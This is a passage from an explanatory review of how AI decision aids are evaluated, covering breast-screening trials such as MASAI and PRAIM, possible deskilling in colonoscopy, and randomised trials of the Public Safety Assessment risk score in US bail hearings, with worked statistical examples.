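The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Recalls rose by 8%, which chance could explain, and false positives hardly changed. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, mainly because only 7.2% of the scans scored 10 and so needed a second reader. Nobody measured how many hours this saved.

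Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 80,033 women by risk score. In the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 scans that scored 10, one for every 212 that scored 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 that scored 7 or less. These figures include only the cancers that radiologists found, so the low-scoring scans may be less safe than they look. A radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully, and a cancer missed for that reason would make the score appear more accurate than it was.

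### Why finding more cancers is not enough

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Radiologists would have found other cancers at the next screening anyway, perhaps with the same result for the patient. A programme could therefore raise its detection rate without helping anyone.

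The types of cancer in MASAI give a mixed picture. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. None of the extra in situ cancers in the milk ducts was low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. Hernström and colleagues reasonably take this as a good sign. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

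The detection rate also leaves out the cancers that radiologists missed. Some of these show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years if no further screening is planned. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. Lång told Live Science, for *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", though MASAI didn't measure deaths.

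Interval cancers make a good audit measure because the evidence for them doesn't depend on the screening decision. A woman or her doctor notices a symptom, a biopsy confirms the cancer, and the cancer registry records it, however the radiologist or the AI classified the scan. Unlike an employer, which learns nothing about the applicants it rejected, a screening programme can learn which of the women it cleared had cancer.

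Some interval cancers do not result from a reading mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked again at the scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed 17% of the cancers, that 41% had left no visible sign, and that the rest had shown small signs of varying importance. This makes it hard to treat a single programme's interval cancer rate as an error rate. The problem is smaller in a randomised trial, because both groups should have about the same number of cancers that no one could have seen.

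Whether a new model appears better than the old one can depend on the audit measure. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara that MASAI used with a newer one on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative result, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, against 45.0% for the older version.

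### The final result and the 20% margin

MASAI's main question was whether AI-supported screening led to an unacceptable increase in interval cancers. This is a non-inferiority test. Instead of asking whether the new method is better, it asks whether the data rule out its being worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. For MASAI, Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20%:

R = interval cancer rate with AI / interval cancer rate without AI

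The AI group would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for R lay below 1.2.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates, R, was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group passed. The best estimate is a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

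AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* overstates this result by describing it as a reduction in interval cancers. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant. The result also passed only narrowly. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and by the usual approximation, two more in the AI group would have raised the upper limit above 1.2.

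Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading workload. It amounts to a judgement about how many extra missed cancers might be acceptable in return for fewer readings, which can't be settled by statistics. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise is about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. If 41% of interval cancers are invisible on the earlier scan, as in the review of 46 cases, all the extra ones would come from the other 59%, so a 20% rise overall would be a 34% rise in the cancers that a reader had some chance of seeing.

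The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the group screened without AI (75 against 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). Sensitivity, here the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The gain in sensitivity is less certain than it looks. The AI group had about 420 known cancers (338 + 82), and the control group about 355 (262 + 93). Random allocation should have given the groups similar numbers of women with cancer, so most of the 65 extra are probably cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never. If none of the 65 needed to be found at that screening, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 273/355, or 77%, and remove about half the gain. The next screening round will help to show how many were found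 early and how many were overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have come to light without screening. Early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group next time, but overdiagnosis would not.

### Which part of the package worked

In the AI group, one radiologist instead of two read most of the scans. Radiologists also saw risk scores, could turn on the AI's marks on the scans, and had an instruction about the riskiest 1%. MASAI tested these changes together against ordinary double reading, so it can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of the marks.

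Removing a second reader doesn't by itself find any cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the other parts of AI-supported screening. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* gives this some support. Cancer detection was about the same as before in studies that used AI to sort scans (ratio 1.02). In two American studies, radiologists who saw the AI's marks during a single reading found 31% more cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 10% fewer to 91% more.

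The scores may also have changed how radiologists looked at the scans. Lång and colleagues expected that knowing the risk would make readers more suspicious of high-scoring scans and less suspicious of low-scoring ones, and they wanted to use this bias. Other designers hide the AI's output from readers to avoid this bias. A trial with four groups could measure the effects of sorting and marks separately by giving one group both, one only sorting, one only marks, and one neither.

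### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was more than four times as large as MASAI but was not randomised. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use viewing software with AI. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI software. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

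The AI worked differently from MASAI's. It tagged 56.7% of scans as normal in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it offered a "safety net". If a radiologist read one of these scans as normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Because radiologists gave their opinion before seeing the alert, the record shows when the AI changed it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second reader might have caught some of them.

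After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000, so overdiagnosis is a greater worry here than in MASAI. The study was published before interval cancer results were available.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before deciding which software to use. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult scans. The control group therefore had a disproportionate number of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to abandon their original analysis plan.

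Their new method estimates *e*, the chance that a scan with a given pair of readers and a given AI tag ended up in the AI group. It gives each scan in the AI group a weight of 1 − *e* and each control scan a weight of *e*. If two radiologists read 100 normal-tagged scans and used the AI viewer for 80 of them, *e* is 0.8. The 80 AI scans count for 80 × 0.2 = 16, and the 20 control scans count for 20 × 0.8 = 16. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of readers and tags.

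The results depend heavily on these weights. Before adjustment, detection was about 7% higher with AI (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and the recall rate was 16% higher (44.5 against 38.4). Weighting more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recall. The detection rate changed in the expected direction, since the AI group had more normal scans. But the weights can balance the groups only on the readers and the tag. If radiologists also moved scans between viewers because of something they saw in the image, the comparison is still biased, and nobody can tell how much or in which direction.

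Eisemann and colleagues tested for remaining bias by running the analysis on a fake intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. MASAI needed no such correction, because each woman was counted in her randomly assigned group, whatever the radiologist did afterwards. PRAIM's strength is its range of sites, machines and readers, which makes it more plausible that MASAI's gain in detection would hold elsewhere.

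### Newer trials and the limits of the human check

Radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM could still read every scan, but in AITIC, a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, the AI cleared low-risk scans that no person read. A summary by cancer.fr (2026) reports that workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. However, recalls rose by 14.8% and failed the trial's non-inferiority test.

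PRAIM indicates what human readers add on low-risk scans. In its AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with about one for every seven in the AI group as a whole. A programme in which radiologists stopped reading such scans would spare many healthy women a recall but would miss those 20 cancers. Other cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed may appear later as interval cancers.

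People can also overrule the AI when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google system's. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated, mostly in cases where the first reader and the AI disagreed. The final decisions were about as accurate as those of two human readers and needed 46% fewer screen readings, but 53% more cases went to arbitration.

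Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings (interval cancers). After arbitration, 8.8% were still flagged. Arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, 80 of them for interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening. They also removed nearly 3,900 false alarms. Some of the 93 recalls were correct only by luck. Experts had located the cancer on the scan in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who finds nothing in the marked area and clears the woman is making a sensible decision on the evidence shown.

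Warren and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 49.2% with AI, compared with 80.5% in MASAI. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found in the next screening round, so the difference doesn't show that one system was worse.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Aberdeen in which AI gave an extra opinion after ordinary double reading. The AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. People reviewed those scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine screening had found. People had already cleared four of the 11 at arbitration. The study also simulated using AI as the second reader on some scans. The main version, which included the extra opinion, would have cut the workload by up to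 31%, and one version without it would have cut the workload by 44%. But a simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that no colleague would also read the scan.

The Aberdeen figures leave out 4,992 women whose images never reached the AI because of a coding error, and another 1,260 whose images it couldn't read. Thresholds need checking at each site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's system on live cases without using its results, the scans differed enough from past ones that the threshold had to change.

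AI is used differently in each of these studies, so an average of their results would mean little. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the detection rates of MASAI and two other trials, but advises against using the pooled result because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

### Why good predictions may not improve judgement

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly what radiologists do with an AI prediction. Professional radiologists assessed past chest X-ray cases under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predicted probabilities of disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. Each radiologist estimated how likely various diseases were, and the researchers compared the estimates with those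 of a panel of expert radiologists.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' estimates. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions made the estimates better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The researchers traced this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same image.

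An invented example shows how these errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI then gives a warning that is also four times as common in patients with pneumonia. The correct rule is:

new odds = old odds × (how much likelier the warning is with pneumonia than without, given the shadow)

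If the AI has detected something unrelated to the shadow, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. If it has only detected the same shadow, its warning adds nothing and the chance is still 31%. A radiologist who always treats the warning as new evidence but only doubles the odds arrives at 8 to 9, or 47%. That estimate is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the first error but increase the second.

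Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help. The tasks differed from those in MASAI, which may explain the apparent conflict between the findings. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, whereas a probability is hard to check against the image. MASAI also changed who read which scans, and confirmed cancers by biopsy rather than by a panel's opinion.

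The detection ratio in MASAI rose from 1.20 for the first 80,000 women to 1.29 for all of them, and Hernström and colleagues suggest this was because radiologists were learning to use the system. The published counts imply a ratio of nearly 1.6 for the last quarter of the women, but there were so few cancers that the rise could be due to chance.

### What happens to skill

Over a longer period, practice with AI could have the opposite effect on what doctors can do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists colonoscopy and breast screening among the uses of AI with the best-supported benefits.

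Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

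| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points in examinations without AI had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It fits the idea that doctors who get used to AI pointing out growths search less carefully when it is off.

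A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same months. The two periods had different patients, and adjusting for age and sex leaves other differences between them. The centres also did many more of these examinations in the second period, 1,382 against 795, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it in the first period. Since AI usually raises detection, something else may have lowered it both with and without AI. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and compare unaided detection at all centres over the same period. This study gives good reason to look for loss of skill but doesn't establish it.

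If radiologists' skill does decline, the human check weakens where these screening programmes rely on it most. In MASAI, a single radiologist was the only human reader for more than nine scans in ten, and radiologists kept false alarms down by rejecting most of the AI's highest-risk flags. A less skilled radiologist would find it harder to judge which flags to reject. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage over-reliance. Two years of recruitment may be too short to reveal over-reliance, and a programme that adopts AI everywhere no longer has a control group to compare against.

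Keeping a random 5% of scans on double reading without AI would restore only a weak comparison. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, it would cover 5,000 women and about 25 detected cancers, too few to distinguish a 20% fall in detection from chance. Programmes could instead use seeding, as exam boards do, by hiding past scans with known outcomes among the ordinary ones and turning the AI off for them. With 200 known cancers a year, a fall in detection from 80% to 70% would probably be detectable. The seeded scans should include some that showed visible signs of cancer in women who later had interval cancers, since a test using only cancers that radiologists originally found would be too easy.

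## Risk scores in bail hearings

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home before the trial, and on what terms. The court finds out whether the people it releases return for their hearings and whether the police arrest them again, but it can't find out what the people it keeps in jail would have done if released. A breast screening programme, by contrast, eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed.

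Many courts now give judges a risk score to help with bail decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that critics say cash bail discriminates against poor defendants, and that a growing number of states are replacing it with risk assessment.

### The errors that detention hides

Suppose a judge decides 100 cases, releases 75 people and holds 25.

| | Would be rearrested if released | Would not be rearrested if released | Total |
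|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 15 (error) | 60 (correct) | 75 |
| Held | unknown (correct) | unknown (error) | 25 |

The judge wrongly released 15 people and wrongly held between 0 and 25, so the judge's error rate is between 15% and 40%. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases get a label (a known outcome).

An algorithm's errors are also only partly visible. The records show whether the 75 people the judge released were rearrested, including any the algorithm would have held, but they can't show whether the 25 people the judge held would have been rearrested if the algorithm had released them. An analyst could assume that those people would have behaved like released people with similar criminal records. But if the judge held them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, this assumption would make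 the algorithm look safer than it is.

### The trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that more than 40 American jurisdictions have adopted, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. It uses nine factors covering the person's age, current charge and criminal history, including past convictions and missed court dates. It doesn't use race or gender. A fixed formula turns these factors into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent offence. A second formula combines the scores with local policy and resources to recommend terms of release.

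Dane County, Wisconsin, and Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, a court commissioner, whom most of the studies call a judge, chooses between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. This choice doesn't fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay the bail and others are given a signature bond but held for another authority.

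*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a study in which an administrator calculated the PSA for every case but put it in the file only if the case number was even. The judge and the lawyers saw it in about half the hearings. The researchers recorded the type and size of bail, and followed each case for two years to see whether the defendant missed court, was arrested again or was arrested for a violent offence. They also knew what the PSA would have recommended in the cases where the judge did not see it.

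*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial to compare decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. It treated each decision as a choice between a signature bond and any amount of cash bail. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with score (948 cases) |
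|---|---|---|
| Both favoured a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both favoured cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge gave a signature bond, score favoured cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set cash bail, score favoured a signature bond | 89 | 70 |

The judge disagreed with the score slightly less often after seeing it, in 24.5% of cases rather than 30.1%. But the share of people given cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it. The score favoured cash bail in about 36% of cases.

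### How random assignment gets round the missing outcomes

Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. Cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested is a false positive, and a signature bond for someone who is then rearrested is a false negative. Researchers can observe only the false negatives in each half of the trial, but they can still calculate the difference in false positives between the halves.

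Some share of all arrestees would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because the trial assigned cases at random, that share should be the same in both halves, apart from chance. Each of these people either got a signature bond, which is a true negative (TN), or got cash bail, which is a false positive (FP). So, writing 0 for the judge alone and 1 for the judge with the score:

TN₀ + FP₀ = TN₁ + FP₁

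and therefore

FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁

Everything on the right can be observed. If the judge correctly released fewer people with the score than without it, the judge must have unnecessarily imposed cash bail on that many more people.

The simplest estimates in Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* show how this works for rearrests. With the score, the share of all cases in which someone got a signature bond and was rearrested rose by 1.9 percentage points. The share with a signature bond and no rearrest fell by 2.3 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have risen by 2.3 points. Errors therefore rose by 4.2 points in total, although nobody knows the total error rate with or without the score.

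This reasoning depends on the score affecting people's later behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing at which the commissioner told a defendant, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." If hearing that made the defendant behave differently, the two sides of the equation would no longer match. That probably matters little. Supervision, which the PSA's recommendation also covers, is a likelier problem. If judges who saw the score ordered closer monitoring for some people on signature bonds, and the monitoring prevented arrests, a signature bond meant something different in the two halves. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave supervision conditions out of their analysis.

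### Working out a bound for the score alone

No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so researchers can't measure the score's error rate in the same way. They can still put limits on the difference between its error rate and the judge's. Where the judge and the score agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so the difference depends only on the cases where they disagreed.

When the judge was not shown the score, the judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond where the score favoured cash bail, so the outcomes are known. If 45 of those people were rearrested (this number is invented, the others are real), the judge was wrong about those 45 and the score was wrong about the other 150. In the remaining 89 cases, the judge set cash bail where the score favoured a signature bond. The number of these people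 who would have been rearrested if given a signature bond is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 89.

| | None of the 89 would be rearrested | All 89 would be rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors | 45 + 89 = 134 | 45 + 0 = 45 |
| Score's errors | 150 + 0 = 150 | 150 + 89 = 239 |
| Extra errors by the score | 16 | 194 |
| As a share of 943 cases | 1.7% | 20.6% |

The score makes more errors even under the assumption most favorable to it. With more rearrests among the 195, the lower limit could have fallen below zero, in which case the data would not have shown whether the score makes more errors.

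The other half of the trial narrows the range. Judges who saw the score set cash bail against its advice in 70 of 948 cases, or 7.4%, compared with 9.4% for judges who didn't see it. Since the two halves contain similar people, some people whose outcomes are hidden in one half have counterparts in the other whose outcomes are known. Suppose that for every 1,000 cases in one half, 100 people whom the score would release were released and rearrested, and another 94 were given cash bail. If those 94 had also been released, between 100 and 194 people would have been rearrested in total. If the figures in the other half are 115 and 74, the range there is 115 to 189. The true figure has to fit both ranges, so it lies in the narrower one. Comparing people with similar records narrows the limits further.

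The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful, so Ben-Michael and colleagues give them separate weights:

total cost = false negatives + *c* × false positives

Here *c* is the harm of one unnecessary cash bail divided by the harm of one release that ends in a rearrest. If *c* is 1, the two count equally and the total is the number of errors. If *c* is 2, one unnecessary cash bail is as bad as two such releases.

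### What the accuracy comparison found

The table gives the differences in percentage points, adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, with rearrest as the outcome. The upper limits for all errors come from adding Shin's other figures.

| | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with score, compared with judge alone | +1.8 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| Score alone, compared with judge alone | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
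| Score alone, compared with judge with score | −5.8 to +0.2 | +4.2 to +10.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

There is no clear evidence that the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. Shin's standard error of 3.6 points gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points fewer errors to 11 points more, so the score could have modestly reduced errors or considerably increased them. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore go too far when they write in the 2025 journal version of their paper that the judge's error rate was "unchanged".

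Using the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The difference was statistically significant overall and among men and non-white arrestees, but inconclusive among women and white arrestees. The ranges in the last two rows account only for missing outcomes, and sampling error would widen them. So counting the two errors equally doesn't quite settle the comparison between the score alone and the judge alone, although the lower limit for all errors is above zero.

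Given those limits, the judge alone must have the lower loss if *c* is above about 0.6 (4.0/6.7). After allowing for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude this confidently only if *c* was at least 1.78. The trial therefore gives no clear answer to someone who thinks a rearrest is worse than unnecessary cash bail. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. Only 5% of cases led to a violent arrest, so nearly all the extra cash bail would have fallen on people who would not have been arrested for violence. The score was not clearly better at any value of *c* between 0.01 and 100.

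The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and prompted it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices too would have led to much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since the researchers tried only one model, which is now old, and gave it no other information about each person.

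They then looked for when a judge should see or follow the PSA. With rearrest as the outcome, the best rule was to provide it only when the violence flag was raised and both other scores were fairly high. The rule for when to follow it was similar. The flag was raised in only about 300 of the 1,891 cases, so a court using these rules would ignore the PSA most of the time. Showing the PSA selectively lowered the error rate by only one percentage point compared with never showing it, and following it selectively lowered the worst-case error by only 0.4 points. Shin's code picks each rule and measures its gain on the same cases, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

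The data were interim, covering about half the cases and half the follow-up period. Shin warns that the team used them only to illustrate the method, not to draw substantive conclusions. This warning is easy to miss because the paper has section headings such as "AI-Alone Decisions Are Less Accurate Than Human Decisions".

### The full trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results to the county. The score changed decisions modestly. For example, among people with a rearrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the judge could see the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge couldn't. But 28% of people in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. There was also no significant effect on missed court dates, violent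 arrests, days in jail or racial fairness. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), found tentative signs that the PSA led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA didn't predict behaviour well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

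The second explanation also reveals a limit of the accuracy comparison, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. They count cash bail as correct if the person would have been rearrested on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the rearrest. A judge could therefore become much more accurate by this standard without preventing many crimes. If the 5% estimate is right, even perfect decisions could have changed the behaviour of only about one person in 20.

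In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County courts would receive the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. This ended the comparison group four years before the final report.

### Studies that favour the algorithm

Two well-known studies are much more favourable to algorithms. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. They concluded that it could be used to reduce crime substantially without jailing more people, or to jail far fewer people without increasing crime. It would also have reduced the share of jailed people who were Black or Hispanic.

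The researchers had no randomized trial, so they relied on the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, both judges see similar people. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the 10 that the algorithm rates as most risky. Say 18 of the 90 missed court and the algorithm removes 6 of them. That leaves 80 releases, 12 of whom missed court. If 15 of the strict judge's 80 releases missed court, the algorithm made better choices about whom to hold than the strict judge did.

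This comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it can test only which of the lenient judge's releases the algorithm would hold. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges hold. Any claim that a court could safely empty much of its jail depends partly on how those people would behave, so it needs further assumptions. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) is more cautious and uses New York data to put bounds on how many defendants of each race would offend or miss court if judges released everyone.

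Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The data came from one American city and started in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Again using differences between judges, they compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. For 90% of judges, overrides led to more misconduct, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

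### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how often each algorithm holds people. Kleinberg and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues compare judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, which tests whether the judges or the algorithm better rank people by risk. In Dane County, following the score at its own threshold would have meant cash bail in about 11 percentage points more cases than under the judge's decisions. A harsher rule nearly always looks worse there because about 25% of arrestees were arrested again and, if both kinds of error count equally, cash bail reduces total errors only when the person is more likely than not to be rearrested.

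As a rough calculation of the threshold's effect, suppose a clerk kept the judge's bail decisions and then set cash bail for another 10.7% of all arrestees, chosen at random from those the judge had released. If a quarter of these people would have been rearrested, false negatives would fall by 2.7 points and false positives would rise by 8.0. Both figures fall within the limits for the score alone. The trial's results are therefore consistent with either a score that ranks people badly or one that ranks them about as well as the judge but recommends cash bail too often. Ben-Michael and colleagues could test this by moving the threshold until the score recommended cash bail as often as the judge set it. By the same arithmetic, a judge who never set cash bail might have made fewer errors than the real one.

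The algorithms also differ. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs from a large set of local cases, while the PSA is a checklist of nine factors used in many places. If the PSA predicts as poorly in Dane County as Griffin and colleagues suspect, its failure there is weak evidence about how a better model would do. But predicting well on past cases is an easier test than a live trial, where judges may ignore the score or change how they work. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't observe any judge using their model.

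The studies also address different questions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) separates how well a tool predicts, how it compares with a judge, and how it changes what the judge does. A tool can compare well with a judge and still have little effect on what the judge does. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had access to the algorithm, so their result doesn't show whether those judges would have done better or worse without it. The judges in Dane County might also have resembled the better 10%, in which case the two results would not conflict.

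Angelova and colleagues treat the risk of misconduct as the only thing judges may lawfully consider. If a judge releases a moderately risky person who would otherwise lose a job or the care of a child, and that person misses court, the release counts as a poor override. Whether it is a mistake depends on the law and on what the judge is supposed to value, which can't be determined from data on misconduct. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They found that the algorithm's gains didn't come with more violent crime or more minority defendants in jail, and they write that anyone using such a tool has to specify what the decision is meant to achieve. Their checks address judges' concerns about violence and race, but not about a defendant's family or work.

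### Following the advice more often

Even if most overrides are mistakes, there is little evidence that having judges follow the algorithm more often would help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Release decisions soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct barely changed over the whole period. This is somewhat at odds with the same researchers' finding about overrides, though the change was brief and affected only one kind of recommendation.

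Judges may follow advice for reasons that have little to do with the information it provides. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that this happened even though the risk predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on official advice has some protection if that person commits a crime. An audit that measures only agreement with the algorithm would count the increase in agreement as greater trust in its predictions.

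Results from places that adopted a score along with other reforms are even harder to interpret. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched to the PSA from another risk assessment in 2014 and also changed its bail policies. MDRC reports that the county then released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, but the PSA may have contributed little to this improvement. Dyevre concludes from the research as a whole that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

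A second randomised trial of the PSA avoids one of the problems in Dane County. *Triage Score* (2026) describes how judges in four Utah counties made the first release decision from paper files, with no live hearing, so they couldn't tell the defendant about the score in court. They saw the charges, a police statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in cases assigned to receive it, the PSA. They couldn't learn anything from the defendant's manner or from lawyers' arguments, so if judges in Dane County did well because of what they saw and heard in the courtroom, the PSA should help more in Utah.

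## Legally required audits of hiring tools in New York City

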